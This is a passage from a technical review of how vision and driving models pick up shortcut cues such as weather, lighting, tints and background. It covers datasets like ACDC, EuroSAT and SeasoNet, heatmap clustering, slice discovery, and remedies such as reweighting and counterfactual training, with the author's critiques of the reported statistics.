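Video is harder to edit than still images because a generator that edits each frame separately may draw the same puddle differently in each one. *AutoMT* (2025) edits a single image and uses a video generator to continue from it, but its edits add or replace objects rather than change the weather. *AutoWeather4D* (2026) changes footage of real drives to show fog, rain, snow or midnight. It works from a G-buffer, a record of the shape and surface at each pixel that graphics software uses to compute lighting. It was tested on 120 scenes with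 data-centre graphics processors, so it needs far more computing power than a filter. Earlier methods that reconstructed scenes in 3D could handle only static ones, which rules out most traffic.

### Driving the same road twice

The remaining method is to wait for real weather. For *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) drove around Switzerland in fog, rain, snow and darkness, then repeated each route by day in clear weather. They used the camera's GPS readings to match each frame with the nearest one from the clear drive. The dataset has 4,006 images taken in bad conditions, each paired with a clear one. The driving took several days, and labelling every pixel took an average of 3.3 hours per image.

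Real pairs contain no editing artefacts, but they differ in more than the weather. The roads, buildings and signs stay the same, but the images match only approximately, and the traffic and pedestrians change between drives. A test track can keep the pedestrian the same too by using a dummy, as some legally required night tests of cars do.

Sakaridis and colleagues also changed the camera's position, mounting it in front of the windshield for the clear and night drives but behind it for fog, rain and snow. If a network does worse in the rain, the glass or the drops on it might be part of the cause, along with the rain in the street. The pairs of clear day and night images do not have this problem.

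ACDC also gives an unusually direct estimate of signal loss. Annotators first labelled only what they could make out in the bad-weather or night image. They then used a matching clear image and the original video to fill in or correct the rest. The pixels that changed in this second step are the ones the conditions had obscured. DeepLabv3+, a standard network, scored a mean IoU of 59.2 at night and 73.5 in rain. When it received credit for marking the obscured pixels as unreadable, its scores rose to 67.1 and 75.0. Hidden regions therefore lowered its score by at most about 8 points at night and 1.5 in rain.

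Training on the wrong conditions lowered scores more. The table gives DeepLabv3+'s scores after training on different sets of images. Cityscapes is a separate collection of clear daytime scenes.

| Trained on | Tested in fog | At night | In rain | In snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, clear days | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
| ACDC, fog | 68.7 | 40.7 | 63.5 | 59.1 |
| ACDC, night | 58.5 | 59.2 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
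| ACDC, rain | 65.2 | 46.0 | 73.5 | 63.5 |
| ACDC, snow | 59.2 | 38.0 | 69.3 | 70.5 |

Training on night images raised the night score from 25.0 to 59.2. The test images were the same, so signal loss cannot explain the 34-point difference. A network trained on rainy days scored 46.0 at night without seeing a night image, so about 21 of the 34 points must have come from something other than darkness that the ACDC images share, perhaps the camera, the Swiss roads or poor visibility. As in Rößle and colleagues' test, training on a single condition rules out a lighting shortcut.

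The scores date from 2021 and are outdated, but researchers still use the images. Mahin and colleagues measured their night losses on ACDC in 2026, and Ruck and colleagues took both their clear photographs and their photographs of real bad weather from it. Neither group compared the same network's outputs on the two images in each pair, which would best isolate the effect of the light.

### Systems that plan the driving

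Some newer systems plan the car's path directly from camera images. Three studies from 2026 test whether systems that plan or decide how to drive rely on irrelevant objects, the car's own speed or language as shortcuts. None changes the weather or light in the images.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, audit planners that keep an internal list of the objects around the car. They delete one object from the list and measure how far the planned path moves, which gives the object's influence, I. They also estimate from its position, speed and type how plausible it is that the object could affect the car, on a scale from 0 to 1 called ρ. Leaving out a term for how much an object's influence varies between environments, the score is

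reliance on an irrelevant object = I × (1 − ρ).

The synthetic test scenes included a planted shortcut, braking for mailboxes. Mailboxes had an average influence of 0.84 and a plausibility of 0.06, for a score of 0.79, above the threshold of 0.5. Vehicles in or entering the car's path had a similar influence, 0.76, but a plausibility of 0.78, so they scored only 0.17. The audit identified the planted shortcuts with an F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.50 for a method that used influence alone.

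Guo and colleagues also define three families of changes, each with its own measure:

| Change | What the plan should do | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Add or delete an irrelevant object | stay the same | Causal Stability Index |
| Change a relevant object, such as a car ahead that brakes | respond in the right direction | Causal Response Index |
| Shift the style of the scene, such as day to night | stay the same | Causal Consistency Score |

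The consistency score was at least 0.99 out of 1 throughout the synthetic tests. This isn't strong evidence about night driving, because the shift changes the planner's list of objects rather than a camera image. A planner could score 0.99 and still hit a pedestrian the detector missed.

Guo and colleagues audited SparseDrive, a published planner, on 81 frames of real driving data. Deleting a relevant object moved the path by an average of 0.046 of its length, and deleting an irrelevant one moved it by 0.005. However, the most influential irrelevant object in each frame moved the path by 0.048 on average, which they take as a sign of occasional severe reliance on irrelevant objects. This compares a maximum with an average. Each frame contained roughly 40 irrelevant objects, so the largest effect will usually be far above the mean. A fairer comparison would be with the most influential relevant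 object in each frame.

They then removed the flagged objects from SparseDrive's list. Its stability rose only from 0.887 to 0.896, while its average distance from the human driver's path grew from 0.89 to 0.96 metres. This result provides little evidence that removing the objects made the planner safer, although Guo and colleagues argue, perhaps rightly, that the distance measure cannot detect a change in causal reliance.

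Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, retrain a planner so that it relies less on the context of a scene. Their aim is to average over contexts:

P(plan | do(scene)) = Σ P(plan | scene, context) × P(context)

If light were the context, and a planner braked for a certain shape 90% of the time by day and 50% by night, with 70% of driving by day, the formula would give a 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78% chance of braking at any hour. CausalVAD uses clusters instead of recorded light or weather. It sorts the network's internal descriptions of objects, road markings and movements into 19 clusters, then subtracts the part of each description that the clusters predict. Some clusters might reflect darkness or rain, but Tang and colleagues did not test for this.

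The CausalVAD paper tests how much the planner relies on the car's own speed. When the recorded speed was set to zero, the original planner's average error rose from 0.74 to 6.94 metres, and CausalVAD's from 0.54 to 4.80. These increases are similar in proportion, by factors of 9.4 and 8.9, so they are weak support for the paper's conclusion that CausalVAD depends less on speed. A planner should also take speed into account, because it helps predict where the car will be in three seconds. The results for turns, which are rare in the training data, are more convincing. The original planner's error rose from 0.75 metres on straight roads to 1.07 in turns, while CausalVAD's rose from 0.55 to 0.69.

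Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, studied vision-language models, which take in images and produce text. They trained five small open models to watch accident videos and then choose whether to stop, slow down or keep going. Some versions also learned to explain what would have prevented the accident before they chose. Oh and Lee then masked part of the video and counted how often the decision changed. For one model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the results were:

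| Masked part | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Object that caused the accident | 45.7% | 52.4% |
| Irrelevant object | 45.7% | 54.6% |
| Patch of background | 45.8% | 51.9% |

People changed their decisions much more often when the cause disappeared than when something else did. The model's decisions showed no such difference, with or without the explanation. Oh and Lee conclude that learning to explain made the models more cautious without making them reason from the scene. The masking results support this, but a 46% change rate for a blank patch of background is suspiciously high. If the model's answers vary from run to run, they might change nearly as often with no mask at all. Repeating the test on the untouched videos would show whether they do.

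In another test, Oh and Lee added text to videos of normal driving, and the results complicate the idea that the models follow language patterns. With the explanation, Qwen chose to stop or slow down in 69% of these videos without added text, 72% with text about hazards and 79% with harmless text. Alarming words therefore cannot account for the extra caution, although adding text had some effect.

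### Reacting to the edit instead of the weather

The main objection to edited images is that the network may react to traces of the editing rather than to the weather. DRIVE-C contains a probable example. Aher describes the mildest level of each filter as barely perceptible, yet the baseline model gave clips with the mildest fog an average health score of 0.057, compared with 0.380 for clean clips and 0.132 for clips with the heaviest rain. A faint haze should not be worse for a camera than a downpour, so the model is probably responding to something in the fog filter other than reduced visibility.

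A sham edit can measure this effect. The tester runs the image through the same editor but asks for a change that should not matter, such as turning a clear day into a clear day. Oh and Lee placed masks over the background for the same purpose, and Guo and colleagues inserted an irrelevant object beside the road that a sound planner should ignore. Guo's team needed this test because their first stability test deleted the same objects that one of the repairs had already removed, so that repair got a perfect score whether or not it had fixed anything.

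Suppose a detector finds 90 of 100 pedestrians in daytime photographs, 82 after a sham edit and 70 after the editor has turned day into night. The night edit cost 20 pedestrians, but 8 of those losses also occurred when the light stayed the same, so

effect of night = (90 − 70) − (90 − 82) = 12.

This is still only an estimate, because painting a night scene changes more of the picture than repainting a day and probably leaves more traces. The tester can also turn each photograph into night and back again, which probably overstates the artefacts because it takes two large edits. If the detector finds 78 pedestrians after the round trip, the effect of night is probably between 8 and 12 pedestrians.

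Real pairs provide an independent check. If the same detector finds 80% of the pedestrians on real night drives along the same streets, the real loss is 10 points, which matches the corrected estimate rather than the raw loss of 20. Ruck and colleagues cite earlier work in which synthetic snow and fog reduced detection about as much as real weather did, which is encouraging for those conditions. The check matters more for night, which was the hardest condition for editors to produce. ACDC suits this check because the camera was outside the windshield on both the clear and the night drives.

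## Searching for cues nobody has named

Turning day into night or blanking out a vehicle tests a cue that someone already suspects. Nobody would have suspected the bubbles in Dietterich's insect photographs. Other methods don't require a suspected cue. They look for training images that had an unusually strong effect on the model, groups of images in which the model relies on different pixels than usual, or groups on which it makes unusually many errors. A person then has to look at the images and work out what they share.

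### The blue tint in EuroSAT

EuroSAT contains 27,000 small Sentinel-2 images, each showing one of ten kinds of land cover. The dataset's compilers made ordinary colour pictures from the satellite's 13 spectral bands, and about 3% of these pictures have a blue tint. In *A Survey of Identification and Mitigation of Machine Learning Algorithmic Biases* (2022), Risser, Picard and colleagues attribute the tint to uncommon atmospheric conditions and suggest that it can lead a classifier to mistake land for water. No metadata marked the tinted images, so the team first had to find them.

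They used influence functions, which estimate how much each training image shaped the model. The direct way to find out is to remove one image, retrain, and repeat this for every image, which takes far too long. An influence function estimates the result from the trained model alone:

change in the model from removing image z ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹ × g(z)

Here n is the number of training images, g(z) is the gradient (how steeply the error on image z changes with each of the model's adjustable numbers), and H describes how sharply the average error curves around the trained values.

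Suppose a model is a single number fitted to ten measurements, nine of them 0 and one of them 10. The best fit is their average, 1. If the error is half the squared distance, H is 1, and the formula estimates that removing the 10 would lower the fitted number by 0.9, while removing a 0 would raise it by 0.1. The true changes are a drop of 1 and a rise of about 0.11. The 10 has about nine times the influence of any 0, which is why a ranking by influence tends to place rare images near the top.

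Risser's team trained a simple four-layer network on EuroSAT and found the blue tint in seven of the 25 most influential images. At a rate of 3%, fewer than one would be expected, and the probability of seven or more by chance is below 1 in 100,000. So the tinted images were unusual for the network, but that doesn't mean it had linked blue to a particular label, since the lone 10 was also influential with no label involved.

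The researchers had noticed the tint by eye, so they could choose a way to bring it out. They converted the images from red, green and blue to hue, saturation and brightness, then used a clustering algorithm to sort them into ordinary images, images of large dark rivers and tinted images. The algorithm found the rest of the tinted images, but only after people had spotted the cue, and they might have missed a subtler tint.

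To measure the effect, Risser and colleagues trained networks to tell rivers from highways, the two classes with the worst results in the ten-way task. The training set had 3,750 images, 123 of them tinted, and the test set had 1,250, 63 of them tinted. They trained each of three network designs ten times, and the error rate was considerably higher on the tinted images.

It is tempting to conclude that the networks mistook blue highways for rivers. The survey reports more errors on tinted images, but not which way the errors ran. A simple tally would settle that. Suppose the 63 tinted test images show 32 highways and 31 rivers, and a network gets 16 of them wrong:

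| Possible explanation | Highways called "river" | Rivers called "highway" | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tint makes everything harder to recognise | 8 of 32 | 8 of 31 | 16 |
| The network treats blue as a sign of water | 14 of 32 | 2 of 31 | 16 |

The error rate is 25% in both rows. If errors in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 would occur about once in 240 tests. The tester should make the same tally on clear images, because the network may favour one answer regardless of colour.

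Even if the network clearly leaned towards "river" on tinted images, it could have learned to do so in different ways. The tinted training images might mostly show rivers, in which case the atmospheric tint predicted the label. Or the tint might be unrelated to the label, and the network learned from clear images that rivers are bluer than roads. The shortcut would then be blueness, which unusual atmospheric conditions would trigger. Counting the rivers among the 123 tinted training images would help to distinguish these explanations.

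One result hints that the network may have learned to treat blue as a sign of water. In a typical training run, the loss (the error measure that training reduces) rose slightly on tinted images during the first four epochs, or passes through the training data, while the overall loss fell. That would happen if the network first learned the rule from clear images and then applied it to tinted highways. Risser and colleagues attribute the rise to "a minor confounding effect". But tinted images are rare and look unusual, so the network might well do badly on them at first for other reasons.

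### Which remedies worked

The team then tried several remedies on ResNet18, a standard network and the best of their three designs on tinted images. Reweighting, which makes some training images count for more than others, had little effect. They had chosen the weights to bring a ratio called disparate impact to 1. For the answer "river", it is

disparate impact = P(model answers "river" | tinted) / P(model answers "river" | clear).

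They point out that this ratio measures how often the model gives a particular answer, not how often it is wrong. The network in the top row of the table above answers "river" for 31 of the 63 tinted images, nearly half. If it also gives that answer for half of the clear images, the ratio is close to 1 despite the extra errors.

The failure may also help identify the cause. If the weights gave tinted images the same balance of rivers and highways as clear ones, they removed any link between the tint and the label, and a shortcut that depended on that link should have weakened. I would count the failure as weak evidence against such a shortcut, though, since reweighting often has little effect on a network that ends up fitting every training image.

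Retraining only the last layer of a network pretrained on a large collection of everyday photographs gave disastrous results, but retraining every layer for just five epochs worked very well.

Training for longer from a random start worked about as well. In the typical run, the loss on all training images had levelled off by epoch 12, but the loss on tinted test images kept falling until epoch 145. That is about three times as long as training would have run under the standard practice of stopping based on overall test loss. However, Risser and colleagues chose the stopping point by watching the tinted test images, so their score on those images is probably too good, and a fair test needs a second set.

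The team partly blames the rarity of the tinted images, and the success of longer training is consistent with that. But longer training would also help if the network had learned to treat blue as water and needed many more epochs to learn the exceptions, so its success doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Clustering the heatmaps

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts images by the pixels a model used. SpRAy begins with a heatmap for every image in a class. To make each heatmap, the software passes the model's output score back through the network layer by layer, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron has a share of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4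 and 2. The pixels' shares add up to the original score.

The software then compares every pair of heatmaps:

similarity = e^(−d² / 2σ²)

where d is the distance between the two heatmaps and σ sets how quickly similarity falls off. A clustering algorithm groups heatmaps that resemble each other, and a person inspects the groups.

Lapuschkin's team applied this to an older type of classifier, which they had trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. The pictures it labelled "horse" fell into four groups. The heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider in one group, and hurdles and other riding scenery in another. In the other two, one of upright pictures and one of wide ones, they highlighted a source tag, a line of text crediting the picture's origin. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the classifier's score for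 "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

A neural network trained on the same collection did not rely on the tag but used a different shortcut. The network accepted only square images, so the software padded the others at the edges. In aeroplane images, the padding was mostly plain blue, presumably because it continued the sky, and the network used it to recognise the aeroplanes. The team had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. The clustering exposed the pattern, and changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

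A heatmap can point to a source tag or a padded border because each occupies a definite part of the picture, but it can't do the same for a tint or the brightness of the tank pictures. If it highlights a road under a blue tint, it looks the same whether the network used the road's shape or its colour. Delzer and Bender explain that clustering can partly overcome this limitation by using shares from deeper layers, where separate groups of neurons may respond to colour and shape even though the two overlap in the image. People can't read those deeper maps as pictures, so they have to judge each cluster from the photographs in it.

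Their 2026 reproducibility study tested how well this works on five datasets with known cues, none of them from satellites or driving. Two of the cues resemble light and weather. In a synthetic dataset, the task was to tell whether a small red square was dark or bright, and the background's brightness predicted the answer. In microscope images of tissue, the task was to find cancer, and images from the two hospitals had different colour casts. The other cues were the opacity of a watermark, the sex of the person in a portrait, and the size of an ovarian follicle.

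Each dataset except the follicle data had 1,000 images for training and validation. In the most lopsided versions, 98% of the images in each class had the cue paired with that class, leaving ten exceptions per class. On the background-brightness data, a ResNet-18 scored 97.5% in validation. On a test set with equal numbers in all four groups, it scored 51.1% overall and 1.8% in its worst group.

SpRAy found the brightness cue almost perfectly. In one class, all ten images it marked as exceptions were exceptions, as were nine of eleven in the other. It did much worse on the colour cast. In a version where the healthy tissue came equally from both hospitals, 71% of its assignments to one hospital and 65% of those to the other were correct, against 50% for guessing. In the most lopsided version, it produced no usable labels for healthy tissue. It also failed completely when the cue was the sex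 of the people in the portraits.

These results took a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so Delzer and Bender plotted the heatmaps as points and outlined the clusters by hand. They tried many settings, and the best network layer varied with the cue. They also knew what they were looking for and doubt that someone who didn't could have got the same results, which is a serious weakness in a method for finding unknown cues.

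Two of the failures, however, look more like discoveries. In the tissue data, SpRAy grouped images by a black bar that appeared on a few pictures from one hospital, all showing healthy tissue. In the portraits, it often grouped people by background colour. Delzer and Bender treat both as distractions because they wanted labels for the planted cue. But an engineer searching for unsuspected cues would want to know about both, and could then test whether the network relied on them.

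### Repairing a model with the labels it yields

Delzer and Bender wanted the labels because many methods for correcting a shortcut need to know which images belong to which group. They compared five such methods, each applied to a network that had already learned the shortcut:

- **Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR)** retrains only the last layer, on a small set with equal numbers from every group.
- **Group DRO** retrains the whole network and gives more weight to the groups with the highest error.
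- **P-ClArC** finds the direction in the network's internal description of an image that corresponds to the cue, and removes it.
- **RR-ClArC** finds the same direction and retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it.
- **Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD)** generates altered images that change the network's answer. A teacher picks out those in which the true class has stayed the same, and the network retrains on them with the correct label.

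The table gives the average accuracy over the four groups for the lopsided brightness data and for the colour-cast data that SpRAy could label. "True" means the method received the correct group labels, and "found" means it received SpRAy's labels.

| Method | Brightness, true | Brightness, found | Colour cast, true | Colour cast, found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 51.1 | 51.1 | 75.4 | 75.4 |
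| DFR | 52.1 | 52.1 | 81.8 | 77.5 |
| Group DRO | 61.3 | 64.2 | 81.0 | 77.0 |
| P-ClArC | 78.6 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 76.5 |
| RR-ClArC | 79.6 | 86.8 | 75.1 | 75.8 |
| CFKD | 94.5 | not needed | 75.4 | not needed |

DFR, Group DRO and P-ClArC each gained about six points on the colour cast with correct labels, but only one or two with SpRAy's labels. The poor labels therefore removed at least two-thirds of the benefit.

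CFKD came first in six of the nine tests across all the datasets, and second in two others. It needs no group labels, but it needs a teacher that can classify images without relying on the shortcut. Delzer and Bender's teacher was a network trained on a balanced version of the same data, which nobody would have if the cue were unknown. In practice, an expert would have to judge the generated images. CFKD also needs an image generator and used the most computing. Its failure on this colour-cast data remains unexplained.

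The other four methods also need enough exceptions in the validation data to choose good settings. In the 1,000-image datasets, each of the smallest groups had only two validation images, so accuracy on each group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. RR-ClArC did better on brightness with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones, which only luck in choosing the settings can explain. CFKD avoids this problem because Delzer and Bender chose how long to retrain the model based on how often the teacher agreed that an altered image had changed class.

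### Searching the errors

Slice discovery is an automatic search for slices, which are describable subsets of the data on which a model makes unusually many errors. In the earlier example of a thousand photographs, it should pick out the 50 photographs of tanks under a clear sky, all of which the weather rule got wrong. If every tank in the test set were under cloud, the rule would make no errors on tanks and the search would find no slice among them. Heatmap clustering doesn't have this limitation, because it can use images that the model classified correctly, as with the horses.

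Some tools search without a list of possible cues. Spotlight looks for clusters of errors in the tested network's internal representation of the images. DOMINO and SVM-FD use representations from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, and then try to describe the result in words. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) compared all three on 202,599 portraits, using a classifier that often failed to recognise people in hats as people.

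Spotlight's top slice had an error rate of 92%, but the tool doesn't describe it. DOMINO's top slice contained 64% of all the errors and had captions such as "a photo of the vocalist person". SVM-FD correctly described its slice as people wearing hats, but the worst errors depended on combinations of attributes, such as women in hats. Gannamaneni's team also rated the tools lower because their slices overlapped little with the worst groups in a fixed list of attributes. That seems a little unfair as a test, since the tools are meant to find things that aren't on a list.

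Their own method starts with a list that safety experts could write. CLIP labels each image for every attribute on the list, and a search program called SliceLine then tries each attribute and each pair. It ranks them by

score = 0.95 × (slice error − overall error) / overall error − 0.05 × (images outside slice / images inside slice),

so a slice ranks higher if it is both bad and large.

CLIP's labels contain mistakes, which blur the difference between groups. People therefore check 60 images per label, and the program corrects for the mistakes they find:

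true error = [a × q − b × (1 − p)] / (p + q − 1)

Here a is the error rate on images with the label, b is the rate on images without it, and p and q are the shares of those two sets that CLIP labelled correctly. Suppose a detector misses 30% of pedestrians labelled "night" and 10% of those labelled "day", and 80% of the night labels and 90% of the day labels are right. The corrected miss rate at night is then (0.30 × 0.9 − 0.10 × 0.2) / 0.7, or 36%. The formula assumes that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, but Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this is not always true.

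They ran the search on pedestrians in three collections, leaving out the smallest figures:

| Data | Overall miss rate | Worst slice found | Corrected miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K (driving) | 5.7% | occluded, not blurry | 22.1% |
| Cityscapes (driving) | 1.5% | adult, dark skin | 10.5% |
| RailSem19 (railways) | 64% | young, dark skin | 100% |

Some of these figures are unreliable. All five of the worst BDD100K slices include "not blurry", and it would be odd if pedestrians were harder to detect in sharp images. Only 48% of the images labelled "not blurry" were sharp, and 71% of those labelled "blurry" were blurry. The correction therefore divides by 0.48 + 0.71 − 1 = 0.19, so an error of one percentage point in the measured miss rate for "not blurry" becomes an error of nearly four points in the corrected rate. In the railway data, the reported gap between the worst slice and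 the average implies a corrected miss rate of 110%, apparently capped at 100%.

The list covered age, sex, skin colour, clothing, blur, occlusion, size and, for the railway, construction workers. It did not include weather or light, so the search could not find slices defined by either, but they may still have affected the results. The second-worst BDD100K slice was pedestrians in dark clothing who were not blurry, and CLIP probably labels more clothing as dark at night. BDD100K records the time of day and the weather, so both could easily be added to the list without relying on CLIP.

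The search also counted only missed pedestrians. To include false alarms, the list would have to describe nearly everything a detector might mistake for a person. When false alarms aren't counted, misses in a slice called "night" could be due to signal loss just as well as to a learned expectation of empty streets.

### Testing what the search finds

Gannamaneni and colleagues warn that a slice may show a correlation without a cause. Researchers usually test for causation with counterfactual images. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) included this test in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, their search for misleading cues that affect large vision-language models. The training data for these models is far too big to audit for correlations.

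OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about real images and got 11,225 wrong. It then reviewed its errors and attributed 1,717 of them to a misleading cue. People agreed in 194 of these cases. In one example, an image showed someone holding an umbrella in sunshine, and the model answered that it was raining. The model inferred the weather from an object, which is the reverse of the tank story.

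For each case, an image generator produced ten pictures with the cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. The team kept a case only if at least one of three models scored at least 30 percentage points lower with the cue present. This left 124 cases. About a third of the explanations that both GPT-4o and a person had judged convincing dropped out, though some may have failed because the generated images were poor.

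The threshold also lets some false explanations through. With only ten pictures per case, a model that gets half the answers right with or without the cue would still show a gap of at least 30 points in that direction 13% of the time. With three such models, the chance that at least one shows such a gap is about 35% if their errors are independent. Using more pictures per case would make these chance gaps rarer.

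Yang and colleagues then tested 15 models, which scored between 15% and 38% on the 124 original images, below the 41% expected from guessing. These scores exaggerate the problem because GPT-4o had failed all of those questions during selection. The generated pictures containing the cue are a fairer test. OpenAI's o4-mini did best on them, scoring 51%, compared with 82% on ordinary questions. The models all date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

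Prompting GPT-4o to describe possible misleading cues and then ignore them raised its score on the generated pictures from 43% to 58%. Further training helped more. After a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was trained on generated pictures for some of the cues, its score on original images with cues left out of that training rose from 35% to 78%, though each test set held only about 25 images. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 14 points. Yang's team suggests that models rely on these cues for some of their normal performance, which is plausible because an umbrella usually indicates rain.

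## Breaking the link in data collection and training

An improvement from retraining on new images, like the one from the generated pictures, is also evidence of how the original model worked. If an engineer breaks the link between weather and label in the training data, and the retrained model does better on images where the two are unrelated, the original model was probably using the weather to predict the label.

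A remedy usually changes more than one thing. Extra training images, for example, may help merely because there are more of them. To check, the engineer can train a second model on the same number of extra images that keep the old link between weather and object. Suppose a tank detector scores 60% on test images where weather and tanks are unrelated. It scores 64% after training on 200 extra photographs that keep the old link, and 82% after training on 200 extra photographs of tanks in sunshine instead. Breaking the link then accounts for at most 18 of the 22 points gained.

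Some of those 18 points may come from training on many more sunlit tanks, rather than from the detector relying less on cloud. False alarms on empty fields under cloud help to separate the two explanations. None of the new photographs shows such a field, so if the detector raises fewer false alarms there, it has probably stopped using cloud as a sign of a tank.

### Every class in every condition

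In a crossed design, the collectors record every class under every condition, in the same proportions. For the thousand photographs in the tank example, that means 250 for each combination of class and sky. The weather then provides no information about the label. Having some photographs of each combination is not enough, because the original collection had tanks and empty fields under both skies, and the weather still provided 0.53 bits of information about the label.

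Crossing vehicle types with conditions quickly produces many combinations to photograph. Ten vehicle types, four kinds of weather, three times of day and four seasons make 480. Crossing also covers only the conditions that someone thought of. Randomizing the photography schedule breaks links with unlisted conditions on average, though a handful of sessions can still be unbalanced by chance.

Drone datasets fall far short of this. Kiefer, Messmer and Zell (2021), in *Diminishing Domain Bias by Leveraging Domain Labels in Object Detection on UAVs*, counted the labelled objects under each combination of altitude, camera angle and light. In the training images of VisDrone, a large public collection, about 33% of objects are seen from low altitude, at a slanting angle and by day, while about 1% are seen from high altitude, from straight above and at night. UAVDT's training set has no objects seen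 from high altitude and straight above. Existing benchmarks for spotting drones from the ground have a similar gap, as they contain only clear air, even in their night videos, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026).

Satellites make it much easier to collect images of the same land cover under different conditions, because they keep returning to the same places. *SeasoNet* (Koßmann, Brack and Wilhelm, 2022) contains 1,759,830 Sentinel-2 image patches from 519,547 locations across Germany, with separate sets for spring, summer, autumn, winter and snow. The labels cover 33 kinds of land cover and come from a single 2018 map, so a wood keeps the same label in every season.

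Of the locations, 181,480 have an image in all four seasons. Within that subset of 725,920 images, knowing the season doesn't help predict the land cover. The full collection is less balanced, with 218,663 winter images and 500,149 autumn images, although winter images could have up to 10% cloud and 10% snow, compared with 5% cloud and 1% snow in the other seasons. If the missing winter images come mostly from certain landscapes, a link between season and label remains.

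Koßmann and colleagues also trained two standard networks on about half the data, keeping the training and test locations separate. The classifier, DenseNet121, reached an F1 of 84.1% when common classes counted for more and 60.0% when all classes counted equally. DeepLabV3, which labels every pixel, reached a mean IoU of 47.5%. These scores combine all the seasons, so they don't show whether either network used the season. Researchers could test this directly with the balanced subset. They would train one network on forest images mostly from winter and farmland images mostly from summer, train another on the same number of images with the seasons evenly mixed, and test both on balanced images from other places.

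### Datasets stitched together

Large training sets often combine many smaller ones, each recorded by a different team in its own surroundings. Xing, Luo and colleagues trace shortcuts in robot control to this practice (*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, 2025). They tested three policies, the networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. All three were trained on Open X-Embodiment, which holds over a million recordings. When told to put a spoon on a towel, they consistently tried to pick up a can of coke, a task from a different part of the collection.

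To measure the link between what matters for the task (u) and what doesn't (v), such as the camera's viewpoint, they use

link = 2 × I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)),

where I is mutual information and H is uncertainty in bits. For two equally large datasets with nothing in common, this equals 4 / (C + 4), where C adds up the uncertainty about u and v within each dataset. With one task and one viewpoint per dataset, C is 0 and the link is 1. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints in each, C is 8 and the link falls to a third.

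This makes variety within each dataset look more powerful than it is. The mutual information is 1 bit in both cases, because any viewpoint still identifies the dataset a recording came from, and hence the possible tasks. Variety makes the shortcut harder to learn, since the network has to group several viewpoints together, but only overlap between the datasets reduces the mutual information.

The same reasoning explains why more data of the same kind does not break the link. In ten thousand tank photographs with the old proportions, weather would still provide 0.53 bits of information about the label, and the weather rule would still be right 90% of the time. The larger set would include 500 tanks in sunshine instead of 50, which might help a network learn the vehicle, but a collection that has no exceptions would still have none if it were enlarged tenfold in the same way.

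In a simulator, Xing and colleagues built pairs of datasets in which each range of viewpoints went with its own set of object positions. They varied the width of each range, the distance between the two ranges, the number of positions (one to five), and whether the two sets of positions were intermingled or separate. They tested three policies with the pairings swapped. Wider ranges and smaller distances reduced reliance on the shortcut in all three. More positions did not help the policy that received no language instructions.

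Adding variety can also make results worse. One policy's success on swapped pairings fell to zero when the number of viewpoints rose from two to ten, with each of ten tasks given its own viewpoint. Photographing ten sites in ten kinds of weather, one kind per site, would link weather to site in the same way.

They also tried a partial remedy on a real robot arm. Each of two cameras had filmed a different instruction, and when the cameras were swapped, the policy succeeded in 20% of trials. After they added a third object filmed by both cameras, it succeeded in 75% and the shortcut behaviour disappeared. Generating each camera's view from the other's images instead raised success to 55%. The third object also brought extra recordings and a new instruction, so a fair control would add as many recordings in the old pairings. Still, the result suggests that a collector may not need to record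 every combination. If the tanks are all under cloud and the cars all in sunshine, photographing lorries in both conditions might help, though nobody has tested this for weather.

### Reweighting the groups

Engineers who cannot collect new images can give the rare ones more weight in training. If each of the 100 tank photographs that break the weather rule counts nine times, all four groups have equal weight, and the rule's weighted accuracy falls from 90% to 50%. Group DRO sets such weights during training, giving more weight to the groups with the highest error.

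Reweighting requires exceptions to weight. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, trained networks on the waterbird images with and without the 240 birds on the "wrong" background. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

| Method | With the 240 exceptions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
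| Retraining the last layer (DFR) | 90.7% | 15.1% |

When the training data had no exceptions, both remedies did worse than ordinary training. Their own method creates exceptions by cutting out each bird and pasting it onto another background, using a detector trained on 287 roughly marked images. It reached about 92% without any real exceptions. But the waterbird images are themselves cut-outs pasted onto backgrounds, so the method reproduces how the test images were made. It would also transfer poorly to weather, because a sunlit tank pasted under a grey sky is still sunlit, and a network could learn to infer the lighting from the vehicle.

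### Training on pairs of images

Training on pairs of images that differ only in a misleading feature can teach a network to ignore that feature. In *Invariance Pair Guidance*, Surner, Khelil and Bothmann (2025) use pairs such as the same bird on land and on water. For each image, they calculate how much every internal feature adds to the score for each class. If a feature adds 6 to the "waterbird" score on water and 1 on land, training penalises the difference of 5, even if the network predicts the same class both times. A second penalty keeps different classes apart, because the network could otherwise avoid the first penalty by treating all images alike.

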